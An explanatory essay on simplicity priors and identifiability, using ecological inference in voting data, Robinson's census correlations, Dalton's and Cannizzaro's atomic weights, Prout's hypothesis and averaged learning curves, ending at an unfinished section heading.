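# Simplicity priors for inferring hidden structure from aggregate behaviour

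## Why totals do not reveal their parts

Investigators in many fields try to infer a system's internal structure from measurements of its overall behaviour. Chemists try to infer a molecule's formula from the weights of the elements that make up a compound, psychologists try to infer abilities from test scores, and AI researchers try to infer a neural network's computation from its outputs. Such measurements usually fit several internal arrangements. Investigators often presume that the simplest one is real, as John Dalton did when he gave water one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. A simplicity prior formalizes this presumption by assigning higher probability to simpler hypotheses before the investigator considers the data.

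An election gives a small example. In some district 40% of the eligible voters belong to group A and 60% to group B, and overall turnout was 50%. Write a for the share of group A that voted and b for the share of group B. Then

0.4a + 0.6b = 0.5

which is one equation with two unknowns. If nobody in group A voted, b is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If everybody in group A voted, they account for 40 of the 50 points, and b is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Any a from 0 to 1 will do, so long as b takes the matching value between 0.17 and 0.83. The tidiest completion is a = b = 0.5, where the groups do not differ and one number covers both. But a = 0.2 with b = 0.7 fits the total exactly as well. Whoever writes down 0.5 for both groups has made an assumption, and has found out nothing about either group.

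Totals still rule some things out. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce an example that Duncan and Davis published in 1953, on employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these women, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. Even if every nonwhite woman was a domestic servant, at least 6,073 white women were too. The totals therefore put the share of white women in domestic service between 1.6% and 8.8%, a range that is quite informative and requires no assumptions. For nonwhite women, the same totals allow anything from 0% to 100%.

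Adding districts does not help by itself, since each new one brings one more equation and two more unknowns. To get a single answer the analyst has to add an assumption, and the answer then depends heavily on which one. Cho and Manski show this with two invented precincts:

| | Black voters | White voters | Democratic votes | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct 1 | 150 | 350 | 300 | 200 |
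| Precinct 2 | 350 | 430 | 400 | 380 |

If each racial group voted the same way in both precincts (the "constancy" assumption), then 19% of Black voters and 78% of white voters chose the Democrat. If people in the same precinct instead voted alike regardless of race (the "neighborhood" assumption, which is a = b again), then the Democrat got 60% of both groups in precinct 1 and 51% of both in precinct 2. The electorate is deeply split by race under the first assumption and hardly split under the second. Both assumptions reproduce the totals and cut four unknowns to two, so measuring simplicity by counting unknowns gives no reason to prefer either.

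*Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that in most published regressions on data of this kind, analysts impose the neighborhood assumption without realizing they have chosen it.

### Checking the simple answer

The best-known demonstration that inferring parts from totals can go wrong is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Sociologists of the time had no individual data, so they routinely used correlations across areas (ecological correlations) and tacitly treated them as substitutes for correlations across individuals. Robinson used the 1930 US census to compute the same correlation both ways, once across individuals and once across areas using only each area's percentages.

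The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118 across individuals, −0.526 across the 48 states, and −0.619 across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants themselves were more often illiterate than the native born (about 9.9% compared with 3.1%, calculated from Robinson's counts).

Two simple assumptions about individuals both give wrong answers here. An analyst who assumes that individuals follow the pattern of their states gets the sign of the relationship wrong. One who assumes that the groups do not differ puts both at the national rate of 4%, which is less than half the true rate for immigrants.

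The reason is the same as in the turnout example. Each area has a two-by-two table of foreign or native born against literate or illiterate. The ecological correlation depends only on the row and column totals of these tables, but the individual correlation depends on the four inner cells, and many sets of inner cells add up to the same totals. If each group's illiteracy rate had been the same in every area, the areas with more immigrants would have had more illiteracy. They had less, so at least one group's rate must have been lower where there were more immigrants, but we cannot tell which group's from the area percentages.

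The correlation between race and illiteracy, Robinson's other pair, was positive at every level, but it rose from 0.203 across individuals to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. Merging small areas into larger ones raised the correlation even though no individual had changed.

Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes a passage that traces the term "ecological fallacy" to Selvin in 1958 and the idea at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939. Harvard Medical School reported that a public-health team at Harvard later objected that other researchers had extended Robinson's lesson too far, but did not dispute his calculations.

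Simple assumptions can give very different estimates from the same data, and it would be premature to call one good and another bad. *Ecological regression and voting rights* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1990) compared constancy with the neighborhood assumption on voting data from Los Angeles County. Freedman, Klein and colleagues were not neutral, as they were consultants to the county's lawyers in a suit whose central question was whether Hispanic and other voters were polarised. For one candidate in a 1982 Democratic primary, a regression that assumes constancy estimated support at 88% among Hispanic voters and 27% among the rest. The neighborhood assumption gave 57% and 47%. For another candidate, the regression estimated Hispanic support at 231%, which is impossible.

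Ballots are secret, so nobody could check those figures. Party registration was another matter, because there Freedman and colleagues knew the true rates:

| Share registered as Democrats | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 66.8% | 53.5% | 13.3 points |
| Constancy (regression) | 80.5% | 50.1% | 30.4 points |
| Neighborhood | 61.0% | 54.5% | 6.5 points |

The neighborhood assumption came closer, though it still missed half of the gap.

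The assumption of equal rates, at least in its crudest form, does far worse in North Carolina. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, used the state's public voter file, which lists each registrant's race and party. Democrats made up 31.7% of all registrants, so assuming equal rates would put every group at 31.7%. The real figures were 19.5% for white and 73.8% for Black registrants, a gap of 54.3 points. A widely used method by the political scientist Gary King, applied to precinct totals, overestimated the gap at 72 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's method relies on much the same assumption as the older regressions, that a group's behaviour does not vary systematically with its share of the precinct. Whether this is true depends on where people live and how they vote, so it may hold in one state and fail in another,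 and precinct totals alone do not provide a test of it.

### Equivalent hypotheses and Bayes' rule

The same difficulty arises well outside elections, so general terms are useful. The *hidden structure* of a system is its unobserved parts and the way they combine to produce what an observer sees. In the district, that means the two turnout rates and the shares that weight them. *Aggregate data* are totals, averages or overall input-output behaviour, which do not record each part's contribution separately. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they assign the same probability to every observation of the available kind. A structure is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would single it out.

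Economists worked out much of this. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) credits the approach to Koopmans and Reiersøl, whose *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* appeared in 1950, the same year as Robinson's paper. Part of a structure may be identifiable even when the whole is not. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) write in *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, that a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. The structures that fit the district's total all have the same value of 0.4a + 0.6b but different values of a.

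*Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Dynamic Network Models* (2026) studies systems whose members influence one another through a hidden network. If two networks produce the same distribution of observable behaviour, even an infinite sample cannot show which one is right. In machine learning, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) likewise defines models that explain data by unobserved concepts as observationally equivalent when they produce the same distribution of observable data.

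Bayes' rule makes it clear what a preference for simplicity does in this situation. The *prior* is the probability that an investigator gives a hypothesis before considering the data, the *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and the *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D, the rule in its odds form is

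P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If H₁ and H₂ are observationally equivalent, the two likelihoods are the same for any data D of the available kind, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose two groups make up 40% and 60% of an electoral roll, with turnout rates a and b respectively. Under H₁, a = b = 0.5, and under H₂, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. An analyst who favours simple hypotheses gives H₁ prior odds of 4 to 1 over H₂. She then draws names at random from the roll and records whether each person voted, but not which group they belong to. The probability that a person drawn voted is 0.5 under H₁ and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5 under H₂, so no draw changes the odds. After a million draws, she could truthfully report that H₁ has a probability of 80% given a million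 observations, but this would be misleading because 80% was also her prior probability.

Suppose she now draws ten people whom she knows to be in group A and finds that two of them voted. The probability of that result is about 0.044 under H₁ and 0.30 under H₂, so the odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour of H₁ to about 1.7 to 1 against it. These ten observations shifted the odds, which a million of the earlier kind could not do. Hypotheses are therefore *equivalent* only relative to a kind of data. For the same reason, *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), which dealt with input-output measurements, examined which experiments would be needed to determine a system's internal couplings uniquely.

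Two hypotheses can predict the same average without being equivalent. Suppose a and b are the chances that each person votes, independently of everybody else, and the analyst has the totals from many elections in a district of 10,000. Both hypotheses predict 5,000 votes on average, but the totals would have a standard deviation of 50 votes under H₁ and about 44 under H₂, so enough elections would start to shift the odds between them. Real voters influence one another, so this difference is not a reliable test in practice. Still, it helps to check whether the existing data contain information besides the average before falling back on simplicity.

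### Uses and kinds of simplicity

If the odds between equivalent hypotheses always stay at their prior value, any preference between them is only as justified as the prior. People who recommend the simplest hypothesis often mean something that doesn't involve a prior. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher Norton distinguishes simplicity as a sign of truth from two practical uses that are easily confused with it.

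A preference for simplicity can help decide which hypotheses to test first. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that distant galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance. He could have fitted a tenth-degree polynomial, but a straight line is easier to handle. If the line is wrong, new data will probably expose the error sooner, because the polynomial can fit almost anything. Norton points out that starting with the simpler hypothesis is good advice even if straight-line relationships are no more likely than others.

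Engineers condense many experiments on fluid flow in pipes into a single chart. If the chart is only a compact summary of those measurements, any curve that passes close enough to them will do. But when an engineer uses the chart to predict the pressure drop in a pipe that hasn't been built, its accuracy depends on how fluids behave.

In the district, a = b = 0.5 is a sensible first guess to test with an exit poll, and it is harmless if it only restates that turnout was 50%. Treating it as a claim about how group A behaved requires a reason to think that simple answers are more often true, either in general or for this sort of question. Norton denies that any such general rule holds, and thinks that successful appeals to simplicity stand in for background knowledge.

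Simplicity can mean having few parts, as in the old maxim against multiplying entities beyond necessity, or having a short description, measured by the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis in a chosen language. These measures can rank things differently. A salt crystal has vastly more parts than a watch but a much shorter description. Description length also varies with the language, so a ranking by length is only as good as the reasons for choosing that language.

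For a system with inputs and outputs, such as a neural network, a simplicity prior may instead apply to the function the system computes, which is the overall relation between its inputs and outputs, regardless of mechanism. One program may add two digits by counting upwards and another by looking up the answer in a stored table. Both compute the same function, but their parts and descriptions differ. If an investigator has seen the output for every possible input, all the remaining hypotheses compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions cannot distinguish between them. The preference matters only when some inputs are untried, and then it is a guess about their outputs. Good reason to expect a simple function is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect a simple mechanism.

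## Dalton's formula for water

The formula of water is a good test of choosing the simplest answer, because chemists disagreed about it for half a century and then settled it. In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that every element consists of its own kind of atom, and that compounds form when atoms join in small whole-number ratios. Chemists couldn't count or weigh single atoms, so they could only weigh how much of each element went into a compound, which is a total over an enormous number of atoms.

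### The circle of weights and formulas

By modern measurements, 1 g of hydrogen combines with 8 g of oxygen to make water. Suppose a particle of water has m atoms of hydrogen, each of weight 1, and n atoms of oxygen, each of weight w. The oxygen in the particle then weighs 8 times as much as the hydrogen, so

nw = 8m

which is one equation with three unknowns. If m and n are both 1, water is HO and an oxygen atom weighs 8. If m is 2 and n is 1, water is H₂O and an oxygen atom weighs 16. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, lists pairs that run from HO₈ with w = 1 to H₈O with w = 64, and the list has no natural end. Even the right value of w would leave the size of the particle open, since H₂O₂ and H₃O₃ contain the elements in the same proportion as HO. Dalton needed the atomic weights to find the formulas, and the formulas to find the atomic weights.

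Giunta's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of classic chemistry papers, reprints the rules Dalton adopted to avoid this circularity. If chemists can obtain only one compound of two elements, they must presume that it is "binary", with one atom of each, unless they have reason to think otherwise. If they find two, one is binary and the other "ternary", with three atoms. If they find three, one is binary and two are ternary.

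Dalton knew of only one compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so he took water to be HO, in modern notation. He put the combining weights of hydrogen and oxygen at about 1 to 7, which gave oxygen an atomic weight of 7. He also knew of only one compound of hydrogen and nitrogen, so he took ammonia to be NH, and a ratio of about 1 to 5 gave nitrogen an atomic weight of 5.

Constable (2021), in *Ho Ho Ho! When Water was Diatomic*, quotes a passage from the same book in which Dalton allowed that water might be ternary. An oxygen atom would then weigh 14 times as much as a hydrogen atom.

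One odd feature of the rules is that a compound's formula depends on how many other compounds of the same elements chemists have come across. The discovery of a second compound of hydrogen and oxygen would have obliged Dalton to reconsider water, although nothing about water would have changed. Norton says in the rules' favour that they were not entirely arbitrary, because they fitted Dalton's mechanical picture of how atoms join. The results were mixed:

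| Compound | Dalton's formula | Modern formula |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | CO | CO |
| Carbon dioxide | CO₂ | CO₂ |
| Nitric oxide | NO | NO |
| Nitrous oxide | N₂O | N₂O |
| Nitrogen dioxide | NO₂ | NO₂ |
| Water | HO | H₂O |
| Ammonia | NH | NH₃ |
| Ethylene | CH | C₂H₄ |
| Methane | CH₂ | CH₄ |

Dalton was right about these five oxides and wrong about all four hydrogen compounds.

### How the error spread

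Dalton's wrong formula for water, HO, led to a wrong formula for methane by way of his correct formula for carbon monoxide, CO. In carbon monoxide, 12 parts of carbon by weight combine with 16 parts of oxygen, so a carbon atom must weigh three quarters as much as an oxygen atom. A chemist who believes that water is HO takes an oxygen atom to weigh 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and so calculates 6 for carbon instead of 12. In methane, 3 parts of carbon by weight combine with 1 part of hydrogen. With carbon at 6, that gives two hydrogen atoms per carbon atom instead of four.

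Constable gives chloroform as another example. Chemists could estimate from its vapour density that its molecule weighed about 120, and they had the right weights for hydrogen and chlorine. But they took carbon's weight to be 6, so they needed two carbon atoms to reach the total and wrote C₂HCl₃ where the modern formula is CHCl₃.

Chemists also stopped agreeing on which weights to use. Some used 6 for carbon and 8 for oxygen, some used 6 and 16, and others used 12 and 16. Acetic acid is C₄H₄O₄ on the first scale and C₂H₄O₂ on the last. Both formulas give 24 parts of carbon, 4 of hydrogen and 32 of oxygen by weight, so weighing the elements in acetic acid could not show which was right. The German chemist August Kekulé collected 19 proposed structural formulas for acetic acid in his textbook of 1861. He had already put them on a common scale, so chemists disagreed about more than the weights.

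Dalton could in principle have found from weights alone that something was wrong. Giunta applies Dalton's rules to modern analyses, where HO gives oxygen a weight of 7.94 and NH gives nitrogen 4.63. If nitric oxide is NO, it should contain 7.94/4.63, or 1.71, times as much oxygen as nitrogen by weight. The true figure is 1.14, so HO, NH and NO cannot all be right. Large errors in Dalton's data made this contradiction easy to miss. His rounded weights of 7 and 5 predicted a ratio of 1.4, and the best analyses he had ranged from 1.15 to 1.36.

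Even with better analyses, Dalton could not have determined which formula to give up. He could have kept HO and NH and made nitric oxide N₃O₂. He could have kept HO and NO and made ammonia N₂H₃. Or he could have adopted the modern set, H₂O, NH₃ and NO. All three sets fit the accurate weights, and each uses nine atoms in total, so a preference for fewer atoms would not have favoured the modern set.

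By the 1830s many chemists had lost hope of an indisputable general method for finding atomic weights. *On the Birth of Modern Chemistry* (Salvi, 2026) describes how they turned to "equivalents", the weights of different substances that combine with a fixed weight of some standard. Leopold Gmelin's widely used handbook gave 8 for oxygen and 6 for carbon, and wrote water as HO. Equivalents summarize laboratory weighings without committing anyone to a view about atoms, but the formula HO looks the same as Dalton's claim that water contains one atom of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen.

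### Counting particles by volume

Chemists soon had a second kind of measurement. In 1808 the French chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac reported that gases combine in simple ratios by volume when measured at the same temperature and pressure. For example, two volumes of hydrogen and one volume of oxygen make two volumes of steam.

If equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, the two-to-one ratio of hydrogen to oxygen seems to show that water is H₂O, but the volume of the steam doesn't fit if both elements consist of single atoms. If one volume holds a million particles, then two million hydrogen atoms and one million oxygen atoms make one million particles of H₂O, which should fill one volume, but Gay-Lussac found two.

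The Italian physicist Amedeo Avogadro proposed a solution in 1811. He supposed that the particles of hydrogen and oxygen gas are not single atoms, and the simplest version of his idea is that each is a pair. Two million pairs of hydrogen atoms and one million pairs of oxygen atoms supply four million and two million atoms, which is enough for two million particles of water:

2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O

Two million particles fill two volumes, as observed. The same change also accounts for one volume of hydrogen and one of chlorine making two volumes of hydrogen chloride. If the two gases consisted of single atoms, they would make only one volume.

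Avogadro kept a simple relation between volume and number by making the elements more complex. Other chemists made different choices, and their proposals fit the volumes equally well:

| Proposal | Hydrogen gas | Oxygen gas | Water | Particles per volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalton's formula | H | O | HO | Twice as many in oxygen as in hydrogen or steam |
| Berzelius | H | O | H₂O | Twice as many in hydrogen or oxygen as in steam |
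| Avogadro | H₂ | O₂ | H₂O | The same in all three |
| Ampère | H₄ | O₄ | H₄O₂ | The same in all three |

Dalton did not defend the first row. He denied that gases ever combine in exact volumes and blamed inaccurate experiments for making it seem that they do. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius accepted the exact volumes. Salvi explains that Berzelius applied the rule of equal numbers only to elementary gases and held that particles of a compound gas take up more room. This let him reach H₂O without paired atoms. His elements were the simplest in the table, but he needed separate rules for elements and compounds.

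It is hard to say which row is simplest, and the correct one did not look the most natural at the time. In the notes on Avogadro in *Elements and Atoms*, Giunta calls the paired atoms a classic ad hoc hypothesis, since Avogadro had no direct evidence for them and needed them only to make the rest of his theory work. Many chemists also believed that like atoms in a gas repel one another, which would prevent pairs from forming. If like atoms attracted one another, it was unclear why they should stop at pairs instead of clumping into a liquid. Giunta says that simplicity was the only reason to prefer pairs to the groups of four that André-Marie Ampère proposed in 1814.

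Avogadro also noticed that Dalton's weight for a whole particle of water was nearly right. Avogadro's water particle weighed 8.5 times as much as a particle of hydrogen gas, because it contained one unit of hydrogen and half of an oxygen particle that weighed 15. Dalton's method gives the same 8.5 from the same analysis, by adding one unit of hydrogen to a whole oxygen particle that weighs 7.5. (Dalton's published figures were lower because his analyses were less accurate.) Dalton's oxygen particle was half as heavy as it should have been, but he counted a whole one instead of half, so the two errors cancelled and the correct total was no evidence that he had the parts right.

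In 1826 the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas began to measure the densities of vapours, assuming that every elementary gas has two atoms per molecule. His results made sulphur atoms about three times as heavy as chemists had thought, phosphorus and arsenic atoms twice as heavy, and mercury atoms half as heavy. Marc Antoine Augustin Gaudin explained all four results in 1833. Mercury vapour consists of single atoms, phosphorus and arsenic vapours have four atoms per molecule, and sulphur vapour has six. Salvi reports that Gaudin was right about all four but had almost no influence. His explanation also meant that chemists could not work out the weight of an element's atom from the density of its vapour alone, since the number of atoms per molecule might differ from element to element.

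### Cannizzaro's method

In 1858 the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro published a way round this difficulty. He used Avogadro's hypothesis only to find the weights of molecules. If equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, a gas nine times as dense as hydrogen has molecules nine times as heavy, however many atoms they contain. To find the weights of atoms, he compared the amount of an element in many different molecules.

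He set the density of hydrogen gas at 2. On that scale steam has a density of 18 and hydrogen chloride 36.5. Water contains 1 part of hydrogen to 8 of oxygen by weight, so the 18 divides into 2 and 16. Hydrogen chloride contains 1 part of hydrogen to 35.5 of chlorine, so the 36.5 divides into 1 and 35.5. Some of his results were:

| Gas | Weight of molecule | Hydrogen in it | Other element in it |
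|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2 | 2 | none |
| Hydrogen chloride | 36.5 | 1 | 35.5 chlorine |
| Water | 18 | 2 | 16 oxygen |
| Ammonia | 17 | 3 | 14 nitrogen |
| Oxygen | 32 | none | 32 oxygen |
| Chlorine | 71 | none | 71 chlorine |
| Nitrogen | 28 | none | 28 nitrogen |

The hydrogen column contains only 1, 2 and 3, all whole multiples of 1, so Cannizzaro took 1 to be the weight of a hydrogen atom. A molecule of hydrogen gas then has two atoms, hydrogen chloride has one atom of hydrogen, and water has two. The weights of oxygen are multiples of 16, so an oxygen atom weighs 16. Water has one oxygen atom, which makes its formula H₂O. By the same reasoning, a nitrogen atom weighs 14 and ammonia is NH₃.

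The method does not require a density for the element itself. Nobody could measure the density of carbon vapour, but the molecules of carbon compounds contained 12, 24, 36 or 48 units of carbon, so Cannizzaro took the carbon atom to weigh 12.

This too presumes simplicity. The table is also consistent with hydrogen atoms of weight ½ that always occur in even numbers. A molecule of hydrogen gas would then contain four hydrogen atoms, hydrogen chloride two and water four, and every density would be the same. Cannizzaro chose the largest weight that divides evenly into all the observed weights, which requires the fewest atoms.

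Cannizzaro's presumption is easier to refute than Dalton's. A single gas with 1.5 units of hydrogen per molecule would show that the hydrogen atom weighs less than 1. The table contains a similar case. From hydrogen gas and water alone, a chemist would conclude that the hydrogen atom weighs 2, but hydrogen chloride proves this wrong. A conflict between water, ammonia and nitric oxide in Dalton's scheme shows only that at least one formula is wrong, whereas a fraction in Cannizzaro's hydrogen column shows that the weight of hydrogen must be lowered.

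A new compound can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, so each compound that leaves it unchanged supports it. Cannizzaro listed fourteen molecules that contain hydrogen, and all of them contain whole units of it. If hydrogen atoms weighed ½, and odd and even numbers of them were equally likely in any molecule, the chance of fourteen even numbers would be 1 in 16,384. This figure is only a rough guide, because chemically related molecules are not independent draws. But the likelihoods under the two hypotheses now differ, so the evidence can change the odds between them. It does not count against a hypothesis in which some law makes half-unit hydrogen atoms always come in pairs, but a chemist could fairly call such an inseparable pair an atom.

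### Checks from heat and motion

All this still depended on Avogadro's hypothesis, which most chemists doubted. Heating solids provided an independent check. In 1819 the French scientists Pierre Louis Dulong and Alexis Thérèse Petit took 13 solid elements and multiplied the specific heat of each (the heat needed to warm 1 g by one degree) by its atomic weight. The products were nearly equal, so Dulong and Petit concluded that atoms of all elements need the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. An element with heavier atoms has fewer of them in each gram, so its specific heat is lower.

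Silver shows how this helps choose a formula. By weight, about 13.5 parts of silver combine with 1 part of oxygen. With oxygen's atomic weight set at 16, silver's is 216.2 if the oxide is AgO and 108.1 if it is Ag₂O. Multiplying these weights by silver's specific heat of 0.0557 gives about 12 and 6. The product for other elements is about 6, so the oxide is Ag₂O and the one-to-one formula is again wrong.

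The agreement among the 13 elements was less impressive than it looks, because Dulong and Petit chose among several possible atomic weights for some of them. But these choices usually changed a weight by a factor such as 2, whereas the final products all lay within about 4% of one another. More seriously, Norton notes that two of the weights in their table do not match modern values. On the scale where oxygen is 16, cobalt is about 39 (the modern value is 59) and tellurium about 64 (now 128). Both elements fitted the law anyway, which suggests that errors in their specific heats offset the errors in their weights.

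Cannizzaro used the law to settle a dispute about mercury. His gas densities gave it an atomic weight of 200, while other chemists used 100. His figures for the solid elements were:

| Element | Atomic weight | Specific heat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromine | 80 | 0.08432 | 6.75 |
| Iodine | 127 | 0.05412 | 6.87 |
| Mercury | 200 | 0.03241 | 6.48 |

If mercury's atomic weight were 100, its product would be 3.24, about half the others. He then extended the law to compounds by dividing the heat needed to warm a molecule by its number of atoms. For the two chlorides of mercury, which he wrote as HgCl and HgCl₂, this gave 6.13 and 6.22 per atom. With mercury at 100, the same molecules would contain three and four atoms, giving 4.09 and 4.67 per atom.

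Cannizzaro was right about mercury's weight but wrong about the formula of calomel, which he took to be HgCl and is now known to be Hg₂Cl₂. Specific heats cannot distinguish the two, because doubling the formula doubles both the heat and the number of atoms. He chose HgCl because the vapour had a density of 235.5, the sum of 200 for mercury and 35.5 for chlorine. Norton explains in a note that the vapour is a mixture of mercury, at 200, and HgCl₂, at 271, which average 235.5. Cannizzaro had assumed that a gas contains only one kind of molecule, so he mistook this average for the weight of an HgCl molecule.

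Physicists provided another argument for Avogadro's hypothesis. In the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a crowd of fast-moving molecules, pressure comes from collisions with the walls. Take equal volumes of two gases with n₁ and n₂ molecules, of masses m₁ and m₂ and mean squared speeds v₁² and v₂². If the pressures are equal, then

n₁m₁v₁² = n₂m₂v₂²

If equal temperature means equal average energy of motion per molecule, then also

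m₁v₁² = m₂v₂²

Dividing the first equation by the second gives n₁ = n₂, which is Avogadro's hypothesis.

Cannizzaro later called the agreement between chemists and physicists decisive proof. But in 1857 the physicist Rudolf Clausius had argued in the other direction, deriving equal energies from equal numbers of molecules. The chemist Andrew Meldrum objected in 1904 that the two hypotheses depended on each other, so granting either one proved the other. He was right about the algebra, which on its own would only have replaced one circular argument, Dalton's, with another. Dalton had no surplus of evidence, but by 1904 gas densities, specific heats and the composition of many compounds all agreed on the same atomic weights. A wrong value for oxygen would have conflicted with many of these measurements at once.

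### Dalton's and Cannizzaro's reputations

About 140 chemists met at Karlsruhe on 3 September 1860 to settle their atomic weights and formulas. They did not agree on the weights, but at the close a colleague of Cannizzaro's handed out copies of Cannizzaro's paper. Lothar Meyer and Dmitri Mendeleev, who both attended, later studied his system and were persuaded, and it became the standard.

The philosopher of science Alan Chalmers thinks this story overrates Cannizzaro. As Norton reports his view, the story leaves out the debt to organic chemists, who had already worked out structural formulas. These formulas show how the atoms in a molecule connect, which Cannizzaro's methods could not determine.

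Much of the history that Salvi tells supports Chalmers. By 1826 Berzelius had revised his atomic weights with the help of specific heats and crystal shapes, and most were already close to modern values. In 1843 the French chemist Charles Gerhardt noticed that carbon dioxide and water always appeared in organic reactions in even numbers of molecules, as C₂O₄ or H₄O₂ and their multiples. He concluded that chemists should either double the inorganic formulas or halve the organic ones, and he recommended halving. Cannizzaro's reasoning about whole multiples, fifteen years later, was similar. Cannizzaro himself told the Karlsruhe meeting to adopt Gerhardt's system with some corrections. His own contribution was to apply one rule consistently to elements, metals and organic compounds.

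Dalton also has defenders. Constable considers Dalton's rule logical when there was no other basis for a formula, but also blames it for half a century of confusion. Giunta argues that the scheme was fruitful because it gave chemists a reason to compile and compare combining weights. For example, 8 g of oxygen combines with 3 g of carbon or with 1 g of hydrogen, so Dalton's theory suggests that carbon and hydrogen can combine in the ratio 3 to 1 by weight, as they do in methane.

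That is a fair defence of atoms in fixed proportions, but it gives little support to HO as the formula for water. A chemist who believed in H₂O, with oxygen at 16 and carbon at 12, would allow the same ratio for methane, so finding that ratio does not favour either formula. Dalton's rule was a reasonable first guess, and he allowed for exceptions if there was contrary evidence, but he rejected Gay-Lussac's measurements of gas volumes when they provided some.

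### Prout and the weight of chlorine

Chemists also made the opposite mistake and rejected a simple hypothesis that was largely right. In 1815 William Prout observed that atomic weights seemed to be whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen, and he suggested that all the other elements were built out of hydrogen. This would have replaced dozens of basic substances with one. But as measurements improved, some weights were clearly not whole multiples. Chlorine, which stayed near 35.5, was among the worst cases and was one reason chemists rejected the hypothesis.

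The objection holds only if all chlorine atoms weigh the same. Dalton had assumed this about every element. He argued that if some particles of water were heavier than others, some samples of water would be heavier too, and nobody had found any. Giunta points out that atoms of one element can differ in weight (chemists call the different kinds isotopes), but no process then available separated them to a detectable degree. Every sample therefore contained the same mixture and had the same average weight.

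In 1920 Francis Aston showed with a mass spectrograph, an instrument that sorts charged atoms by mass, that isotopes account for most of the departures from whole numbers. Chlorine has atoms of mass about 35 and about 37. If three quarters are of the lighter kind, the average is

0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5

A chemist who could only weigh chlorine in bulk could not distinguish this mixture from a single kind of atom of weight 35.5. Chemists had rejected Prout's simple hypothesis by relying on another simple hypothesis, that an element has only one kind of atom, which they could not test. Cannizzaro's method had the same limitation. It correctly found that 35.5 was the smallest weight of chlorine that enters into compounds, but no chlorine atom has that weight.

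Prout was wrong about some details. Atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons (the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen), and the energy that binds these particles together slightly changes the mass of the nucleus. The masses of single isotopes are therefore within about 1% of whole numbers, but are not exact multiples of the mass of hydrogen.

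## Learning curves and memory search times

Chemists averaged over chlorine's isotopes because they could not separate them. Psychologists often have separate measurements for each person or animal, but average them because single responses are noisy, and then infer a mental process from the average. Very different processes can produce the same averages in both of the following cases. When a group's performance rises smoothly with practice, the natural inference is that each member learns gradually. When the time to search a memorized list grows steadily with its length, the natural inference is that people check one item at a time.

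### Ten learners with one average

Suppose ten people each attempt a task ten times. The first is right on every trial, the second is wrong on trial 1 and right from trial 2 onwards, the third is right only from trial 3 onwards, and so on to the tenth, who is right only on trial 10. Each person jumps from 0% to 100% correct in one step, but the group's score rises in a straight line from 10% on trial 1 to 100% on trial 10.

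Now suppose that all ten learn at the same steady pace, each with a 10% chance of being right on trial 1, 20% on trial 2 and so on. The group's expected score follows the same line. If each sudden learner's jump is equally likely to fall on any of the ten trials, the scatter of the group's score on a given trial is also the same in both cases.

Sudden and gradual learning fit the average curve equally well, but individual records can distinguish them. A sudden learner produces a run of errors followed by a run of correct answers. A gradual learner produces such a clean record only by luck, with a probability of 10! × 2⁹ / 10¹⁰, or about 0.19. The chance that ten gradual learners all do so is about 1 in 20 million, so ten clean records would outweigh almost any prior preference for gradual learning.

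The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports that he concluded averaged data generally cannot reveal the form of individual learning. The paper applies his warning to tasks where people must discover a rule for sorting objects. If people discover the rule suddenly but at different times, the score for each block of trials is mostly an average of those who have found it and those who haven't. The paper's criticism includes averaged curves for humans, monkeys and pigeons that one of its own authors had published.

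Group curves can still rule out some hypotheses about individual learners. If every learner improved along a straight line, the average would be a straight line too, so a curved average refutes that hypothesis. A straight average doesn't confirm it, since the ten sudden learners also average to a straight line.

Many other curves change shape when averaged. Suppose one learner's error rate halves with each block of practice and another's falls by a tenth, and both start at 100%. The average falls to 70% after one block and 53% after two. It loses 30% of its value in the first block, 24% in the second and only about 10% in the eleventh. Both learners keep improving at their original rates, but the average makes practice seem less effective over time. By the eleventh block the fast learner has almost no errors left, so the average follows the slow one.

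This bears on an old dispute about whether learning follows an exponential curve, where each trial removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, or a power function, where that fraction shrinks. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes a way to reconcile the two. Some researchers had reported exponential curves for individuals, and an extensive simulation study in 2001 found that averaging tends to give power-like curves, whether or not the individual curves are exponential. In one case the result is exact. If learning rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean r, the average error after time t is

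1 / (1 + rt)

which is a power function that describes none of the learners.

### Animals studied one at a time

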